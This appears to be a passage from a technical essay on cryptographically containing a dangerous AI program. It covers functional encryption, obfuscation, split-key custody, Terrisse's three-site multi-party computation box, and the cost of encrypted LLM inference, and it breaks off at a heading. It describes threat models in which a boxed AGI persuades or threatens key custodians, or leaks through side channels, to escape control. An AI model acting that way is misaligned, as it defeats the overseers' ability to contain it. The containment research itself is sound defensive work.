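Functional encryption enforces the limit mathematically. An ordinary decryption key opens the whole message, but in functional encryption the holder of a master key can issue a restricted key for a function *f*. Someone with the restricted key and an encryption of *x* can compute *f*(*x*) but learns nothing else about *x*. A commenter on Christiano's post later suggested that the technique was relevant to his box.

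For a box, *x* would be the boxed program, and *f* would run it for a fixed number of steps, apply the arbiter, and return either an approved answer or zeros. The operator would issue one restricted key for *f* and then destroy the master key. Since the box needs only one restricted key, the operator can use a weaker and better understood kind of functional encryption. Cryptographers can use learning with errors to build schemes that are secure for a single restricted key, whereas schemes that stay secure for any number of keys are about as hard to build as general obfuscation.

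### Hiding the key inside a program

Another approach is to build the secret key and the arbiter into one small program and obfuscate it. Anyone could then submit an encrypted answer and get it back decrypted if it passed the arbiter's check, but nobody could extract the key. Christiano mentioned this option in 2010 and thought strong enough obfuscation would be completely adequate.

As described, though, the program would let an attacker read all of Hal's code, one bit at a time. In the example where the arbiter accepts only 89 and 97, the factors of 8,633, the attacker can encrypt those two numbers, multiply both by an encrypted bit of Hal's code, and submit the result. The arbiter accepts the pair if the bit is 1 and rejects it if the bit is 0, because both numbers become zero.

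The obfuscated program therefore also has to check where an answer came from. With verifiable homomorphic encryption, the evaluator attaches a short proof that it performed exactly the prescribed computation, and the obfuscated program decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a forum post about private computation on blockchains, describes one design that combines obfuscation with such proofs. It also notes that verifiable homomorphic encryption is still slow and its software immature.

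Obfuscation has been a problem since 2001, when Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that its most natural form, which they called virtual black-box obfuscation, is impossible. This form requires that someone with the obfuscated code can learn no more from it than someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Barak recounts the result in his survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*.

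The proof constructs a program that no method can obfuscate in this sense. The program contains two long secret numbers, α and β, and has two modes. In the number mode, it returns β if the input is α, and 0 otherwise. In the program mode, it takes another program as input, runs that program on α, and returns "yes" if the result is β. Someone who can only submit inputs will practically never guess α, so the number mode will seem to always return 0. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the number mode to the program mode as input and get "yes", so the code always reveals something they couldn't learn from the outputs alone.

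The theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for every program. The box needs to obfuscate only one program, and Christiano noted that the proof does not exclude success in individual cases. But the theorem still means that the operator needs a specific reason to believe that this program hides its key.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

In the same 2001 work, Barak and his colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, define it roughly to mean that if two programs have the same size and running time and give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute (*x* + 1)² and the other *x*² + 2*x* + 1.

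This does not directly guarantee that a key stays hidden. But if some program of the same size does the same job without exposing the key, the obfuscated version must hide the key too, because otherwise an observer could tell the obfuscated versions of the two programs apart.

iO would also allow a simpler box. The operator could obfuscate a single program that contains Hal, the arbiter and an instruction to print the answer only if it passes the arbiter's check. This program takes no input, so it has only one possible output, say 89 and 97. A harmless program that just prints 89 and 97, padded to the same size and running time, does the same thing. Nobody could feasibly tell the two apart after obfuscation, so by the earlier proof of containment, running the obfuscated Hal would be as safe as running the harmless program. In this design, the proof also covers the release of the answer, and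 there is no decryption key to protect. The arbiter still has to make sure that the answer is safe to read.

This may be why Christiano later wrote that iO "would be the more natural thing to use", though he expected it to be even less competitive than homomorphic encryption. He was answering a reader who mentioned the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Christiano's comment dates from 2018 or later, since researchers announced these flaws in January 2018 (Schneier on Security, *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, 2018).

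Many early candidates for iO turned out to be insecure. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published the first construction that depends only on assumptions cryptographers had already studied for years. One of these assumptions concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. Versions based on lattices might resist quantum computers, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current ones rely on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

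None of this is close to practical use, so an operator who had to run a dangerous program soon could not count on it. When the 2021 construction first circulated as a preprint, Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) estimated that even fairly simple calculations would take days. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, Buterin said in June 2026 that obfuscation is the most powerful tool anyone has conceived in cryptography, but conceded that a secure and usable version is still out of reach.

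### Splitting the key among custodians

Splitting the key is more practical. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* reports that many blockchains that use homomorphic encryption rely on a committee whose members each hold a share of the key and decrypt results together. No member can decrypt anything alone, but enough members together can decrypt whatever they like.

The operator can choose how many shares are necessary. To require two custodians out of three, the operator draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each custodian one point on it. Any two custodians can use their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret equally well. If the secret is 1001 and the line rises by 37 at each step, the custodians receive 1038, 1075 and 1112. The first two can recover the secret by computing 2 × 1038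 − 1075 = 1001. In a real system, the slope is random and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number.

If the custodians reassembled the key to use it, the complete key would exist on one machine again. They can avoid this by decrypting in parts. For example, the toy key (3, 5) can be split into the shares (1, 2), (60, 70) and (43, 34), which add up to (3, 5) when the arithmetic wraps around at 101. To decrypt the ciphertext made up of the list (4, 1) and the number 59, each custodian multiplies the list by their own share, with the same wraparound. The results are 6, 7 and 4, which add up to 17, the same number that the whole key gives, so the group can decrypt without assembling the key.

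But each of these partial results also gives an exact equation involving one custodian's share. Checri and colleagues found that split-key versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS are particularly vulnerable to attack unless each custodian adds noise to the partial result. This noise has the same limits as noise flooding. *HE-OFT* examined a setting with ten custodians and noise eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext, and found that an attacker could average the noise away after about 500,000 repetitions. The system's planned use involved a number of queries of the same order of magnitude. A box that decrypts one answer and then destroys its key would stay far below this limit.

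*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* applies split keys to an AGI that people use continuously. Developers would train and run the AGI under homomorphic encryption, and nobody could submit a question or read an answer without *m* of the *n* shares. An obfuscated program would combine the shares, so that the whole key never appeared in readable form. The custodians, whose identities would be secret, would watch the AGI's inputs and outputs. If they saw bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to make decryption impossible, such as five of nine when decryption requires five. Requiring more shares makes theft harder, but also makes it easier to lose the system by accident.

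Commenters replied that the custodians are the weak point, because they have to read what the AGI writes. It could persuade them that it is harmless, or threaten enough of them to obtain the key. One commenter argued that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would provide nearly the same protection. The proposer agreed that humans are the weakest link but defended the scheme as a marginal improvement. Its main advantage is that a stolen copy of the AGI would be useless without the key, whereas a switch in the server room would not affect a copy running elsewhere.

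The objection about persuasion is weaker for a box, because its custodians would decrypt only one bit from the arbiter and, if that bit was a pass, one approved answer. They would not have to watch the program or judge its behaviour, so a dishonest program would have almost no opportunity to influence them. Splitting the key would then mainly protect against theft and the operator's curiosity. It would still fail if enough custodians agreed to look inside. Terrisse's 2026 design, which splits the program among three computers, depends on a similar trust that the computers will not combine what they hold.

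## Boxes that do not rely on unproven hardness assumptions

Every homomorphic scheme described so far would fail if someone solved the mathematical problem behind it. The one-time pad does not have this weakness, because its ciphertext contains no information about the message. Since 2023 Terrisse has tried to build a box that is secure in the same sense. The hard part is computing on the hidden data, which requires both XOR and AND.

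### XOR without AND

Suppose the operator encrypts each bit of the boxed program with its own random key bit, then gives the key to one computer and the ciphertext to another. Each computer holds a uniformly random string, so neither can extract any information about the program, however much computing power it has. By the containment argument, the program therefore cannot affect either computer.

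*Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2024) examines what two such computers could work out without exchanging messages. XOR is easy because each computer can XOR its own bits. For example, if the hidden bits are 1 and 0 and both key bits are 1, the ciphertext bits are 0 and 1. The computer with the key XORs its two bits and gets 0, and the computer with the ciphertext gets 1. XORing the two results gives 1, which is correct for 1 XOR 0.

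The same method fails for AND. The key holder computes 1 AND 1, which is 1, and the ciphertext holder computes 0 AND 1, which is 0. Together these give 1, but 1 AND 0 is 0. If the key bits are *k*₁ and *k*₂ and the ciphertext bits are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the correct answer is

(*k*₁ ⊕ *c*₁)(*k*₂ ⊕ *c*₂) = *k*₁*k*₂ ⊕ *k*₁*c*₂ ⊕ *c*₁*k*₂ ⊕ *c*₁*c*₂.

The key holder can compute *k*₁*k*₂ and the ciphertext holder can compute *c*₁*c*₂, but both middle terms need one bit from each computer. The blog post *What I Found Trying to Build FHE from One-Time Pads* describes the same obstacle with ordinary numbers. It hides 2 and 3 by adding 5 to each, which gives 7 and 8. Their product is 56, which is 50 too high. Half of that excess depends on the hidden numbers, so someone who has only the keys cannot subtract it.

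A cleverer rule does not help. Terrisse wrote a program that tried every possible pair of rules for two bits, and it found only functions built from XOR. A short proof shows why AND is not among them. Suppose XORing the two computers' answers always gave the AND of the hidden bits. Then the two answers must be equal whenever the AND is 0. The AND is 0 for keys 0, 0 with ciphertexts 0, 0, for keys 1, 0 with ciphertexts 0, 0, and for keys 0, 0 with ciphertexts 0, 1. So the key holder's answer to 1, 0 equals the ciphertext holder's answer to 0, 1. But keys 1, 0 with ciphertexts 0, 1 hide the bits 1 and 1, whose AND is 1, so those two answers would have to differ.

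Two computers that never communicate can therefore run any program made only of XOR gates in perfect secrecy. Such a program can do very little, because each output bit only records whether some selection of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s.

### Liang's quantum scheme

Terrisse first hoped that quantum computers would overcome this limit. His December 2023 plan relied on a scheme from Liang's *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (2013). Liang claimed that the scheme was perfectly secret, could run any quantum program, and needed at most three times as many gates as the original program. Terrisse did not believe this at first, because ordinary homomorphic encryption is so much slower.

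The scheme uses a quantum version of the one-time pad. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The operator draws two random key bits for each qubit. If the first is 1, the operator applies the X gate, which swaps 0 and 1. If the second is 1, they apply the Z gate, which reverses the sign of the 1 part of the combination. Someone without the key bits gets 0 or 1 with equal probability from any measurement of the encrypted qubit.

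Most quantum gates rotate a qubit by some angle. If the pad includes an X, some rotations must be reversed to have the right effect on the hidden qubit. In Liang's scheme, the evaluator uses the key to choose the direction. Another gate, CNOT, performs an XOR by flipping one qubit if a second qubit is 1. Under the pad, it becomes at most three gates, which explains the factor of three.

The evaluator therefore needs the secret key, which lets it decrypt everything. Liang acknowledged this and concluded that the scheme "cannot be used in blind computing", meaning computing by a machine that must not see the data, so it is unsuitable for a box. His proof of perfect secrecy applies to outsiders who intercept the ciphertext. He also proved that an evaluator without the key could perform only combinations of X and Z under the same construction.

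Terrisse also found that the scheme leaks information about the hidden bits, even to observers without the key. Suppose the hidden bits are 1 and 0 and the X keys are both 1, so the ciphertext is 0, 1. A CNOT controlled by the first bit changes the hidden bits to 1, 1. Because the scheme keeps the same key, the ciphertext becomes 0, 0. If the hidden bits had been 0 and 0, the ciphertext would have been 1, 1 both before and after the gate. An observer who sees whether the ciphertext changes therefore learns the first hidden bit.

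The problem extends beyond CNOT. If a program returns to its starting state after two steps for one input and after three for another, the ciphertext also repeats after two or three steps, so an observer who counts them learns which input the operator chose. In effect, the scheme reuses one pad for the program's state at every step, but a one-time pad is secure only for a single use. Liang's theorem does not rule this out because it covers only single ciphertexts, not a series.

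Terrisse emailed Liang about the flaw, but by July 2026 he had received no answer confirming it. However, the CNOT example is easy to check by hand. Anyone can copy the ciphertext of ordinary bits and compare it with a later one, because it also consists of ordinary bits. The scheme is therefore not protected by the fact that unknown quantum states cannot be copied.

### A repair for some gates

The remedy is to change the key at every gate. As in the XOR example, one party holds the key and the other holds the ciphertext. For a CNOT, the ciphertext holder applies a CNOT and the key holder makes a matching change to the key bits. Neither party needs what the other holds. Terrisse showed that this works for CNOT and for two one-qubit gates, H and S, which together generate the Clifford gates. Liang (2014) had already used similar key changes in a second scheme, in *Quantum fully homomorphic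 encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit*, and noted there that his earlier scheme was not suitable for secure delegated computing.

Clifford gates include XOR but not AND. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate circuits that contain only Clifford gates, so a box restricted to them would not use its quantum hardware. To run arbitrary programs, it would need one more gate, usually the T gate, which turns the 1 part of a qubit's state by 45 degrees.

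The T gate fails for much the same reason as AND. *Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chang, Guo and Ren, 2025), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that if the pad includes an X, applying a T leaves behind an unwanted S gate. The ciphertext holder would have to undo that S only when the key bit is 1, without knowing the key bit. Terrisse wrote a program to search for a workaround and found that none exists without spare qubits.

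The usual solution with spare qubits is to give the evaluator the key bits encrypted with ordinary fully homomorphic encryption. Chang and colleagues successfully simulated this method on small circuits, using two spare qubits for each T gate. But an observer who broke the ordinary encryption would obtain the pad, so the box would again depend on an unproven assumption.

Liang's second scheme avoids unproven hardness assumptions by having the two parties communicate. After each T gate, the evaluator sends the affected qubit to the key holder, who removes the unwanted S gate if necessary, adds a fresh random pad and returns the qubit. In 2024 Terrisse planned to try this scheme next. The scheme suits a customer who wants to use a company's quantum computer, because the customer owns the data anyway. In a box, however, the key holder's machine would repeatedly hold both a piece of the program's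 state and the key to it. The machine could then read that piece, so the containment argument would not cover the machine.

### Limits on perfectly secret homomorphic encryption

Terrisse's search covered one kind of construction, but earlier theorems by cryptographers and physicists rule out much more. They apply to compact schemes, in which decrypting a result takes the same amount of work whatever computation produced it. In a scheme that isn't compact, the evaluator could return the ciphertext with a description of the computation and leave the key holder to decrypt the input and run the computation.

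For ordinary computers, the proof considers a server with a large database. A customer encrypts the number of the entry they want, the server looks it up under encryption, and the customer decrypts the reply. If the encryption is perfectly secret, the query the server receives could equally be a request for any entry. So for each entry, some key fits the query and decrypts the server's reply to that entry. The reply therefore contains the whole database, so it cannot be short.

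Quantum communication does not help much, even if the secrecy is slightly imperfect. Lai and Chung (2017), in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, combined the database argument with a known lower bound on quantum communication. If an efficient scheme encrypted each bit in 1,000 qubits, a customer could query a database of 100 million bits by exchanging about 28,000 qubits with the server. But the bound requires at least 80 million qubits if the probabilities of a leak and of a wrong answer are both small, so the efficient scheme cannot exist. The server in this argument only looks up an ordinary bit, so the result also rules out schemes limited to ordinary, non-quantum programs.

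For schemes with perfect secrecy and no errors, Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014) proved in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* that if the evaluator can choose among |*S*| different computations, the encrypted result must take up at least log₂ |*S*| qubits. There are (2^*n*)! reversible operations on *n* ordinary bits, so if the evaluator can choose any of them, the result needs at least about 8,770 qubits for 10 bits and about 31 billion for 30 bits.

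*Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Newman, 2018) extended this to imperfect secrecy. If any two ciphertexts differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable), a scheme for all yes/no functions of *n* bits must communicate at least 2^*n* × (1 − *H*(ε)) qubits. *H*(ε) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability ε, and is about 0.08 for ε = 0.01. Even with this much leakage, 30 bits of input would require nearly a billion qubits.

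Schemes restricted to certain circuits can still be efficient. Newman lists one that handles all Clifford circuits plus a fixed number of T gates, and Lai and Chung devised another for a different family of circuits, also too limited for general computing. *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2022) derives limits that apply to some restricted schemes as well. *Teleportation-based quantum homomorphic encryption scheme with quasi-compactness and perfect security* (2018) proposes a perfectly secure scheme that relaxes compactness, which means decryption may take more work for longer computations.

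*Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on quantum fault-tolerant construction* (Liang and Yang, 2015) states that a perfectly secure scheme for all computations would need exponential storage. Liang's 2013 scheme does not contradict this limit, because its evaluator has the key and the theorem assumes an evaluator without it.

These limits may not constrain a box, because it needs to support only one computation, the fixed interpreter, and log₂ 1 is 0. With a one-time pad, however, the evaluator's ciphertext is a random string independent of the boxed program. Anything the evaluator computes from it is also independent of the program, so the program's result can emerge only when somebody applies the key. Unless the evaluator had prepared an enormous table of results, the machine that applied the key would in effect have to run the dangerous program in readable form. Yu and colleagues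 similarly concluded that, in perfectly secret quantum schemes in general, the computation has to take place on the key holder's side.

### Three computers instead of one evaluator

All these limits assume that the evaluator works alone between encryption and decryption. *Limitations on Transversal Computation through Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) points out that related tasks can be solved with information-theoretic security if the parties can exchange messages during the computation.

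Terrisse's July 2026 proposal uses three ordinary computers to build a box that does not rely on unproven hardness assumptions. It uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute a result from hidden data. In the 1980s, two groups independently discovered versions of MPC that need no hardness assumptions: Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård. Terrisse used a simplified form of the second group's protocol.

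The operator splits each secret number among the sites with the same straight-line method used to split a key among custodians. For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To hide the number 2, the operator picks a random slope, say 3, and sends each site the value of 2 + 3*x*, where *x* is the site's number. For sites 1, 2 and 3, the values are 5, 8 and 11, which become the shares 5, 1 and 4. To hide the number 3 with slope 5, the operator uses 3 + 5*x*, which gives the shares 1, 6 and 4.

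As with the custodians, a single share fits every possible secret equally well, so site 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share, 5, even with unlimited computing power.

To add the two secrets, each site adds its shares. The results 6, 0 and 1 lie on the line 5 + *x*, which hides 5, the correct sum. The sites do not need to communicate, because adding two lines gives another line.

To multiply, each site first multiplies its own shares and gets 5, 6 and 2. These hide the correct product, 6, but they lie on the parabola 6 + 5*x* + *x*², because multiplying two lines produces a square term. Two points determine a line, while a parabola takes three, and there are only three sites. Another multiplication would produce a curve that needs more than three points, and the sites could no longer recover the result. After each multiplication, they therefore move the product back onto a line:

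1. Each site picks a random number, say 1, 5 and 5. It hides its number once on a random parabola and once on a random line, and sends the other sites their points on both curves. Each site then adds up its parabola points and its line points separately. Both totals hide 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, which is 4 modulo 7. No site knows this total, which serves as a mask.
2. Each site adds its share of the mask on the parabola to its share of the product and announces the result. From the three announced numbers, everyone can calculate the product plus the mask, which is 6 + 4 = 10, or 3 modulo 7. This does not reveal the product, because the mask is random.
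3. Each site subtracts its share of the mask on the line from 3. The results are shares of 3 − 4 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7. The product is now on a line again.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second secret | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Product, on a parabola | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mask, on a parabola | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
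| Mask, on a line | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Product plus mask, announced | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 minus the mask on a line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The sites can repeat these steps for as many additions and multiplications as a program requires. Multiplication is possible because the three sites exchange messages, which lets them combine their data under a mask that none of them knows. Two computers that don't communicate can't combine *k*₁ with *c*₂.

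### From numbers to programs

Computers work with bits, so a number system with only 0 and 1 would be ideal, because its addition is XOR and its multiplication is AND. But the method needs a different nonzero number for each site, and 0 marks the place of the secret, so the system must have at least four elements. Arithmetic modulo 4 does not work because 2 × 2 gives 0, which makes it impossible to divide by 2. Terrisse used a system with the elements 0, 1, α and 1 + α, in which α × α equals 1 + α. In this system, addition is still XOR and multiplication is still AND for the elements 0 and 1.

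The operator then treats the boxed program as data for a public interpreter, as in Christiano's box. The operator splits the program into shares, sends one set to each site, and can delete the original. The sites run the interpreter one gate at a time, each on its own shares. If the operator wants an answer, the sites can run an arbiter in the same way and return only their shares of the arbiter's pass-or-fail bit.

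Terrisse tested the method on three cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by fixed rules. In Rule 60, each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its left neighbour, so the sites do not have to exchange anything. With 256 cells, the Python program ran about 133,000 steps a second. Rule 110, which also needs AND and can carry out any computation, ran at about 4,000 steps a second with the same number of cells. The third test, a Game of Life pattern called a breeder, took about one second per step, roughly three times as long as a version without protection.

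These results show that the arithmetic works and that the calculation itself slows down only modestly, by a factor of three. The program kept all three sets of shares on one computer, in separate lists, so the results do not test containment or communication over a distance. A real box would also have to wait for messages to travel between the sites. The factor of three also depends on which ordinary Game of Life program is used for comparison, since such a program can save time by skipping empty regions.

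### Why two sites are not enough

With only two sites, there would be two known points on the parabola that encodes a product, and recovering the product takes three. No other method would work either if the sites must rely on their own random numbers and on information-theoretic security. Terrisse cites a theorem about two parties who each contribute one secret bit and want to compute a yes/no result without revealing anything beyond that result. However many messages they exchange, they can compute only functions built from XOR and constants, which excludes AND.

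To keep the program hidden even if two sites combine their shares, the operator can replace the lines with parabolas. Multiplying two parabolas gives a curve with an *x*⁴ term, which takes five points to determine, so the box needs five sites instead of three. In general, keeping the program hidden from *t* sites that combine their shares takes 2*t* + 1 sites.

### What perfect secrecy covers

Terrisse argues that his box is safe by considering one site at a time. If the boxed program could make site 1's computer explode, the explosion would reveal something about the program, which the protocol rules out. The same argument applies to the other two sites, so he concludes that the program cannot have a visible effect at any of them.

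For a single site, this guarantee is stronger than Christiano's, which depends on a hardness assumption and on the observer's limited computing power. In an ideal three-site box, the data at any one site have exactly the same probabilities whatever the program is. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether simulating the physics of the surrounding room would take more computation than breaking the cipher.

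Any two of the sites, however, hold enough shares between them to reconstruct the program by elementary arithmetic. The containment condition for the three-site box can therefore cover only observers who get data from a single site. For Christiano's box, it covers every feasible observer without the secret key, including one who watches the entire outside world.

Shares can also combine unintentionally. In the simplest split, one machine holds a key bit and another holds a ciphertext bit. Suppose each machine gives off one extra unit of heat when its bit is 1. The heat from either machine alone is random and reveals nothing about the hidden bit. But if both machines are in the same room, the room receives exactly one extra unit when the hidden bit is 1, and either none or two when it is 0, so its temperature depends on the program. Terrisse's argument about each site does not rule out this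 effect, so the sites have to be physically separate.

### Trusting the sites

The proof also assumes that every site follows the protocol. Terrisse left out the original protocols' steps for dealing with participants who deviate. Those protocols guarantee correct results and secrecy only if fewer than a third of the participants deviate, so tolerating one such site would take at least four sites. The boxed program cannot easily cause a deviation, because each site performs a published list of operations on numbers that are random from its point of view. A programming error, an intruder or a dishonest employee is a more likely cause.

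The box's security also depends on the people in charge of the sites not pooling their shares. Under homomorphic encryption, an employee of the evaluator would have to break the encryption to copy the program, but here two administrators working together could copy it in an afternoon. If one organization ran all three sites, its management could order them to do so. Three independent organizations would offer better protection, especially if each had its own reasons not to release the program, but no mathematical proof can guarantee that they will never cooperate.

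Shares stolen from one site will never reveal anything on their own, even to a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, whereas a thief can keep stolen ciphertexts until someone breaks the encryption. The shares become dangerous only if the thief also obtains those from another site, so each site should destroy its shares after the run. A theft from one site is a reason for the other two to destroy theirs at once.

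The box needs truly random numbers and private connections between the sites, and Terrisse assumes both. If a site used a standard algorithm to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence, the box's secrecy would depend on the assumption that nobody can distinguish that sequence from true randomness. Encrypting the connections with an ordinary cipher would require a similar assumption. One-time pads would avoid this but use up a lot of key. In the procedure described above, the sites send one another 12 secret numbers for each multiplication, or 24 bits in the four-element system. A trillion AND gates would use up about three terabytes of random key. The sites would have to share this key beforehand and guard it, but it would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

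### Distance and shielding

Terrisse reports that researchers have confirmed unintended channels between computers up to 87.5 metres apart and suspect that others reach hundreds of metres. He therefore recommends placing the sites at least one kilometre apart, but warns that even this may be too close. Greater distance slows each exchange of messages.

Disconnecting the sites from all other networks would help, though they must still communicate with one another. Terrisse's ideal is three highly secure facilities, with one well-protected cable between each pair. He would also put each computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields, and use signal jammers. The facilities could be underground, like the Pionen data centre, which lies beneath 30 metres of granite and has a door 40 centimetres thick. He acknowledges that neither Faraday cages nor disconnection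 from networks prevents every leak.

These measures can be useful even if they are imperfect, because a leak from one site reveals nothing by itself. The box fails only if data from two sites reach the same place. In this respect it is safer than a sandbox, where a single leak can be enough. But the protection is weaker if all the sites share a defect. Three identical computers in identical enclosures would probably leak in the same way, so the operator should use different hardware and shielding at each site.

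The operator's own computer needs protection too, because it holds the whole program in readable form while it splits the program into shares.

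## What encrypted execution costs

Terrisse measured his threefold slowdown on small cellular automata, whereas an AI performs billions of operations for every word it writes. Each of these operations takes far more computation under homomorphic encryption than without encryption.

### Where the time goes

An old processor running at 2 GHz completes an instruction on two 32-bit numbers in about two nanoseconds. TFHE software on an ordinary processor takes roughly a millisecond to compute a single gate, which is 500,000 times as long, and most instructions need many gates. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 160 gates. Multiplying them by long multiplication takes about 6,000, or six seconds if the gates run one after another. *FHE can't save us* reports around nine seconds for an encrypted 32-bit multiplication.

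Encryption also makes the data much larger. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS and TFHE to run language models. With its settings, a TFHE ciphertext takes up about seven kilobytes and holds one number. A CKKS ciphertext takes up as much as 29 megabytes but holds 32,768 numbers, or about 900 bytes per number. A language model normally stores a number in two bytes, so even CKKS, the more compact format, makes the data about 440 times larger.

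Bootstrapping adds time whenever the noise has to come down, so the total depends on how often the program needs it. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) bootstrapped one CKKS ciphertext in 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) made for AI work. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an open language model from Meta with eight billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does. Bootstrapping took about a fifth of the time in a typical layer.

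The evaluator also has to run the program for the maximum length the operator allows. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally stops when it produces an end marker. The evaluator can't see this marker. If the operator allows 1,000 tokens and the model needs 50, the evaluator does 20 times as much work as necessary.

Ordinary programs slow down most when they access memory. A reader estimated in 2010 that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower. That estimate counted only the memory cells the evaluator has to touch, but each cell also requires encrypted operations. Reading one byte from a hidden address in that memory takes about four billion selections between encrypted bits. At a millisecond each, these would take one processor core 46 days. An ordinary computer does the same read in about 100 nanoseconds,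 so the encrypted read would be about 40 trillion times slower.

### Estimates from 2010 to 2024

Christiano guessed in 2010 that one processor instruction would need about 300 homomorphic operations, many of them in parallel. He thought a program might run "only a couple billion times slower" on dedicated hardware. He wrote that he would not be surprised if people who worked on the problem eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of about 100 with the same provable security.

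He imagined that a large program in a language like Lisp would take 10 times as long to run on 20 times as many processors, which is 200 times the computation. This depended on a kind of encryption whose ciphertexts are larger than the plaintexts only by a fixed factor. He also thought homomorphic encryption was more powerful than a box needs, so a purpose-built method might be faster.

By 2024, an encrypted gate took a millisecond, which implied that programs run gate by gate on an ordinary processor would be at least a million times slower. *FHE can't save us* put the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. An earlier version of the post, *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, called FHE "ridiculously expensive". The range is too optimistic for some operations, since by the post's own figure an encrypted multiplication takes nine seconds instead of a few nanoseconds. That is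 billions of times slower, which is close to Christiano's first guess.

The post overestimates how fast the cost of FHE grows. It estimates that the cost grows like 2^*L*, where *L* is the number of operations that have to follow one another. With bootstrapping, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. In the model that Fan and colleagues ran, the steps other than plain matrix arithmetic require about 1,300 multiplications in sequence. The post's formula implies more than 10³⁸⁸ operations for that run, which took about six minutes.

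### Why neural networks are easier

A typical neural network multiplies every input by the same weights in the same order. It has almost no branches, and it reads its memory in an order that anyone can predict. The reader who gave the 500-megabyte example made this point in 2010, writing that a simulated neural network would be "perfect" if the pattern of connections could be public, because the evaluator would only have to combine each neuron with the ones connected to it.

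The public interpreter is then the network's architecture (the number of layers and their sizes), and the boxed program is the list of weights. This takes far less work than using a general interpreter. Llama 3 8B needs about eight billion multiplications per token. The encrypted processor that Matsuoka and colleagues built takes somewhat under a second per clock cycle and needs at least one cycle per multiplication, so it would take around 200 years to produce a single token.

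CKKS handles the multiplications well because it can pack thousands of them into one operation. The other functions are harder because CKKS can only add and multiply. For example, the network has to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, which takes exponentials and a division. CKKS has to approximate these with long chains of multiplications, which use up the noise allowance.

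Yu and colleagues found that such functions took more than 70% of the time needed to write a token with *Cachemir* (2026), an earlier system that used only CKKS. They moved some of these functions to TFHE, which can look up the answer in a table. Computing 1/*x* took around 45 seconds on an ordinary processor with CKKS and about five seconds with their tables.

Many large language models contain groups of weights called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Under encryption, the evaluator cannot see which experts a token should go through, so it would have to run them all. If a model normally uses one expert in 16, that part of the computation would take 16 times as much work, in addition to the overhead of encryption.

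### Measured speeds in 2026

The timings below are for Llama 3 8B. Processing a prompt and generating an answer are separate tasks, because a model can process all of a prompt's tokens together but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
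| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token after 512 others | One A100, an older Nvidia GPU | 5.2 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token after 512 others | One server processor with 48 threads | 2.3 hours |

Generating one token on the A100 took more than three times as long as processing 128 tokens on one H100 did in the work of You and colleagues. The exact ratio means little because the software and hardware differ, but a gap makes sense because a single token leaves many of the thousands of slots in a CKKS ciphertext empty, and a prompt fills them with useful numbers.

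The evidence is uneven. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of the computation separately and added up the times instead of running the whole model. In an unencrypted simulation, their approximations made the model's predictions about 1.6% worse on a standard measure. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers under encryption, and the model predicted the expected next token in three test runs. But their draft has placeholders instead of results for the quality of the encrypted model's predictions.

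Software has improved quickly. BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, took 602 seconds on one A100 in a system published in 2025. You et al. cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. Adding hardware helps less. Eight H100s processed the Llama prompt only 3.7 times as fast as one, because many steps depend on earlier ones and the GPUs spend time exchanging data.

### The cost of 1,000 tokens

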